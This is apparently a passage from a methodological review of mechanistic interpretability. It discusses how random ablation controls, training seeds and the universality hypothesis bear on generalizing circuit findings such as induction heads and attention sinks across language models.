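Two analyses of the same trained model can also disagree, because the analysis itself involves random choices. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu tested whether a set of heads was responsible for induction by disabling them and measuring accuracy on sequences of random tokens. As a control, Xu disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. If the tested heads matter, disabling them should reduce accuracy much more than disabling the random ones.

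Xu originally drew one control for each of three models, then repeated the draw eight times. The table shows the accuracy after each.

| Model | No heads disabled | First control | Mean of eight more | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65% to 28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75% to 1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85% to 15.60% |

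For Pythia 1B, the first control made the model almost nine times as accurate, which could have looked like evidence of heads that suppress induction. None of the eight other draws raised accuracy as much, and Xu's follow-up tests found no consistent explanation. All the draws used the same weights, so none of this variation came from the training seed.

Xu recommends at least five draws when a control has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one draw adequate when the effect is small. But a small effect in a single draw can also be due to chance. One of the eight Pythia controls reduced accuracy to 0.65%, close to the 0% that Xu got by disabling the supposed induction heads. If that had been the only control, disabling the induction heads would have seemed to have almost the same effect as the control. Drawing several controls every time is safer, and takes much less compute than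 training another model.

If a study analyses *K* runs *m* times each, the variance of its average result is

σ²_run / K + σ²_analysis / (K × m).

Repeating the analysis on one model reduces only the error from the choice of control. Using nine controls instead of one cuts that error to a third, but it doesn't reduce the variation between training runs or show how large that variation is.

Xu also trained a 51-million-parameter model with six seeds. The models had to recall a code word from earlier in the text. In one run, s42, the most important heads were all in the first layer, while in the other five they were in the last three of the eight layers. Disabling the four first-layer heads in s42 reduced its accuracy from 84% to 15%. However, a poorly matched control makes it hard to tell what differed between runs.

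Xu then disabled the heads with the same four numbers in another run, s271, and accuracy fell from 53% to 25%. Xu concludes in the text that both runs use these heads, but reports in a figure caption that disabling one seed's heads in another has no effect. Head numbers don't correspond between runs, so there is no reason to expect the same four to matter in both. The randomly chosen control heads for s271 came only from the last two layers. Disabling any four first-layer heads might have lowered accuracy by a similar amount, and control heads from the first layer would have tested this.

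### Why anyone expects the same circuits

Repeated runs are the direct way to check whether a circuit is common, but researchers had a theoretical reason to expect the same circuits in different models. Olah and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed the universality hypothesis, which holds that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". A feature is something that part of a network detects, such as a curve in a picture. Their reasoning has three steps:

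1. Image models reliably learn the same kind of feature in their first layer, namely filters that respond to edges and stripes at particular angles.
2. Later layers also contain meaningful features, so it would be unsurprising if these recurred in other models too.
3. If the same features recur in neighbouring layers, it would be natural for the weights to connect them in the same way, which would make the circuits alike.

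"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" reports curve detectors in four different image models, along with detectors for boundaries between coarse and fine detail. It calls this anecdotal evidence that the same features form in different models. It also warns that two features can respond to many of the same pictures without being the same, as a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies might. A proper test would identify several features in many models and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each.

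The third step is the weakest, because networks can represent their inputs in similar ways and still combine them differently. Zhong and colleagues argued that this happens in modular addition, though McCracken and colleagues dispute that the algorithms are really different. In Chughtai and colleagues' 50 runs on shuffles, the networks shared a general method but used different representations to carry it out. Runs that differ only in their seed are the easiest test of the hypothesis, because it also covers different architectures and tasks. Agreement between such runs therefore supports only a small part of the hypothesis, while disagreement counts against its strongest version.

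Olah and colleagues thought circuit research could continue even if the universality hypothesis were false. If it is true, researchers could build something like a periodic table of features that applies to every model. If it is mostly false, they would have to focus on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". They also considered an intermediate case, in which some findings carry over between models and others don't.

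### The need for a stated population

Trott starts from what researchers want to conclude instead of what networks are likely to learn:

1. Interpretability researchers usually want to make general claims about models.
2. They can study only particular models, each with its own architecture, starting weights and training data.
3. To generalize from a sample to a population, they need a sample that represents it.
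4. They have no agreed way of choosing a representative sample of language models, and often don't say which population they mean.

Trott concludes that a finding about one model doesn't by itself justify a claim about others. Researchers need to name the population of models they are making a claim about and say in which of the five respects described earlier they expect those models' circuits to correspond. Psychologists faced a similar problem when they drew conclusions about people in general from samples made up mostly of English speakers in Western, industrialized countries.

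The third premise is easier to meet when the members of a population barely differ. A chemist can determine the melting point of pure copper from one sample because earlier samples have all agreed. Repeated training runs could likewise justify relying on one run for some claims about circuits. In Trott's data, one run would give a good idea of when 1-back heads appear in another seed of the same model, but not of which layer they appear in.

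Trott's definition of a model also omits the order of the training data, though it includes the data themselves. Li and colleagues found that order alone can change the algorithm a model learns, so a researcher who generalizes about "Pythia 160M trained on the Pile" should say whether the claim covers runs trained on the text in a different order.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, argue that choosing which population of models to study also means choosing what to explain. In their view, a scientific theory of AI should predict what training will produce, and an explanation of the training process can apply to every model it produces. Most circuit studies instead examine one finished model, often at one checkpoint, so they can't show whether its circuit would appear with another seed. Biderman and colleagues conclude that a theory should describe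 mechanisms at a level that stays the same between runs. "Neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" would be too specific, because another run might use a different neuron.

However, averaging over seeds treats every difference between runs as noise, as Biderman and colleagues point out. This is sensible for differences in a head's index, but not for the difference between the two shuffle-tracking algorithms that Li and colleagues found, because one works better on long inputs than the other. Researchers therefore have to decide which differences matter for their question before they average over seeds.

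### Objections to asking for more runs

A company may want to know only whether the exact model it has deployed contains a certain mechanism. In that case, no other seed is relevant, because that model is the whole population. Trott agrees but says that interpretability researchers have generally sought findings that apply more widely. The company should still repeat the random parts of its analysis, and its conclusion will no longer apply once it replaces the model. It would also need other training runs to support a causal claim, for example that a change in the training data usually produces the mechanism.

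Biderman and colleagues draw the same distinction in research on training data, between how a particular training example affected one finished model and how much that example would matter if someone reshuffled the data and trained again. They complain that researchers often confuse these questions.

Even if automated tools can soon find the circuits in each new model, researchers will still need to generalize from old ones. Trusting a tool on a new model is itself a generalization from the models on which someone tested it. Trott argues that researchers would also need a theory to describe how all those models resemble one another.

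Xu's automatic screen for induction heads shows how such a tool can miss part of a mechanism. The screen selects heads that attend to the token they should copy, so it never flagged L3H15 in OLMoE, which instead attends to the previous occurrence of the current token. Yet disabling L3H15 reduced induction accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer.

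Trott argues that if nobody will train a large commercial model ten times for interpretability, generalizing becomes harder but no less important. Public models aren't a representative sample, because their developers chose them for research or commercial reasons. Some questions need less than a full multi-seed suite. For example, a study of where heads form needs several finished models but no earlier checkpoints.

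Researchers can also study smaller models with many seeds, but they must then assume that seeds affect larger models similarly. That assumption may not hold, since both outlier runs in PolyPythias were at the largest model size. When extra runs are unavailable, it is safest to make a narrower claim.

### One run for each of three models

Xu's *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* shows how much researchers can learn from one run per model. It follows three models that each use about 1 billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are dense, so every token passes through all the weights. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with about 7 billion parameters in total, but each token passes through only 8 of the 64 groups of weights, or experts, in a layer.

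Xu compares induction heads with attention sinks, which are heads that attend mainly to the first token regardless of the text. The paper dates each milestone to the first checkpoint where it appears, while the table gives the full interval in which the milestone could have occurred. The table also lists some other differences between the models.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
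| Design | Dense | Dense | Mixture-of-experts |
| Training text, according to Xu | The Pile | DCLM | DCLM |
| Attention heads | 128 | 256 | 256 |
| Tokens per update | 2.1 million | 2.1 million | 4.2 million |
| Total training tokens | 300 billion | 3,048 billion | 5,117 billion |
| At least three induction heads | 1.1 to 6.3 billion | 10 to 23 billion | By 20 billion |
| Half of all heads are sinks | 80 to 300 billion | 117 to 264 billion | 104 to 419 billion |

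Xu writes in the introduction that these models "factorize cleanly". On this view, comparing Pythia with OLMo isolates the effect of the training text, and comparing OLMo with OLMoE isolates the effect of the architecture. Xu later acknowledges that differences in when sinks first appear could come from either the text or the architecture, which is the better reading.

Pythia and OLMo differ in their training text, but also in their dense design, number of heads and length of training. OLMo and OLMoE differ in the number of tokens per update, which Aoyama and colleagues found strongly affects when induction heads appear. The two models may not share exactly the same text either, since Xu lists OLMo's data as DCLM in one place in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* and as "DCLM-aligned" in another.

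Some of the timing differences may not exist. The three intervals for sinks overlap, so all three models could have reached the halfway mark at 200 billion tokens. OLMoE's induction heads could have formed at any time before its first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, so we can't tell whether they came before or after Pythia's.

Pythia's induction heads seem to have formed earlier than OLMo's. The seed alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because changing the seed typically shifted the emergence point by 16% or less in Aoyama and colleagues' much smaller models. But even ruling out the seed wouldn't show which of the other differences between Pythia and OLMo was responsible.

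It is also uncertain when OLMo's circuit formed. Xu reports that the final circuit has three heads, that one of them passed the threshold only at the last checkpoint, and that no heads dropped out. This seems inconsistent with three heads having already passed at 23 billion tokens.

The most striking difference is that the share of heads that were sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints in OLMo, but rose more gradually in Pythia and OLMoE. Xu attributes this to a combined effect of data and architecture. Showing that the effect of one depends on the other takes at least four models, one for each combination of two datasets and two architectures, and the study lacks a mixture-of-experts model trained on the Pile. It would also take several seeds per combination, because nobody knows whether a second OLMo run would show the same jump. Five seeds for each would mean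 20 runs, all with the same batch size, training length and other settings.

Comparisons within a run are more secure because both sides share the same architecture, text and seed. In all three models, induction heads formed long before half the heads had become sinks, which shows that the two developments can happen at very different times, but not that they always do.

Xu also found no sinks in the first two layers of any model at any checkpoint, and calls this an architectural property that holds "across all 30 runs". These are 30 analyses of three training runs, and the paper's limitations section lists only eight checkpoints for OLMoE instead of ten. Earlier researchers saw a similar pattern in Llama-2-7B, which makes the finding more believable. But a pattern in a few trained models can't show that the architecture prevents sinks from forming in those layers. That would take a proof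 or many runs in which training strongly favored sinks there.

Xu recognizes the lack of repeated runs and says that the findings describe "what these specific runs produced".

### Matching the evidence to the claim

Whether one run is enough depends on the claim. The table separates claims about the studied model from claims about other seeds.

| Claim | Evidence for the studied model | Evidence for other seeds |
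|---|---|---|
| Existence: the circuit forms | One checkpoint that contains it | Several runs, with the number of successes and the length of training |
| Function: these heads do this job | Interventions, compared with several random controls | The same tests in each run, after matching heads by behaviour |
| Timing: it forms at this step | Closely spaced checkpoints, with a stated measure and threshold | The same measurements in several runs, including any that never form it |
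| Place: it forms in this layer | The heads' location at a stated checkpoint | The share of runs that use each layer |
| Necessity: the task depends on it | Disabling the whole circuit and any backup heads | A search for runs that succeed without it |

A few general claims need no repeated runs because they follow from the architecture. In the standard induction circuit, for example, the previous-token head must be in an earlier layer than the induction head, whatever the seed. The two layers can vary between seeds, so a claim about which layers the heads are in needs several runs.

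Finding the same structure in every run doesn't show that it does anything useful. Biderman and colleagues give the example of neurons that respond to only one category of picture. These neurons seemed a promising way to understand image models, but later researchers found that they harmed performance and were left over from an early stage of training. A claim about a structure's function therefore needs evidence from an intervention.

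Timing alone can't show that one development caused another. Biderman and colleagues describe a stronger test. Chen and colleagues had noticed that a language model's internal representation of grammar appeared suddenly, just before its grammatical abilities improved. They then changed when the representation formed and confirmed that it led to the improvement.

A circuit is necessary to a particular model if the model fails without it. Testing this means disabling all the heads that could do the job together, because disabling only one can make a necessary circuit look unnecessary. In Xu's s42 run, accuracy stayed at about 60% or higher when any one of the four important heads was disabled, but fell to 15% when all four were disabled.

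A circuit is necessary to a task only if no model can do the task without it. Disabling the circuit's heads in a trained model can't show this, because a model that had never formed those heads might have learned another method. Finding the same circuit in more successful runs makes it more plausible that the circuit is necessary, but a single run that succeeds without the circuit would disprove that claim.
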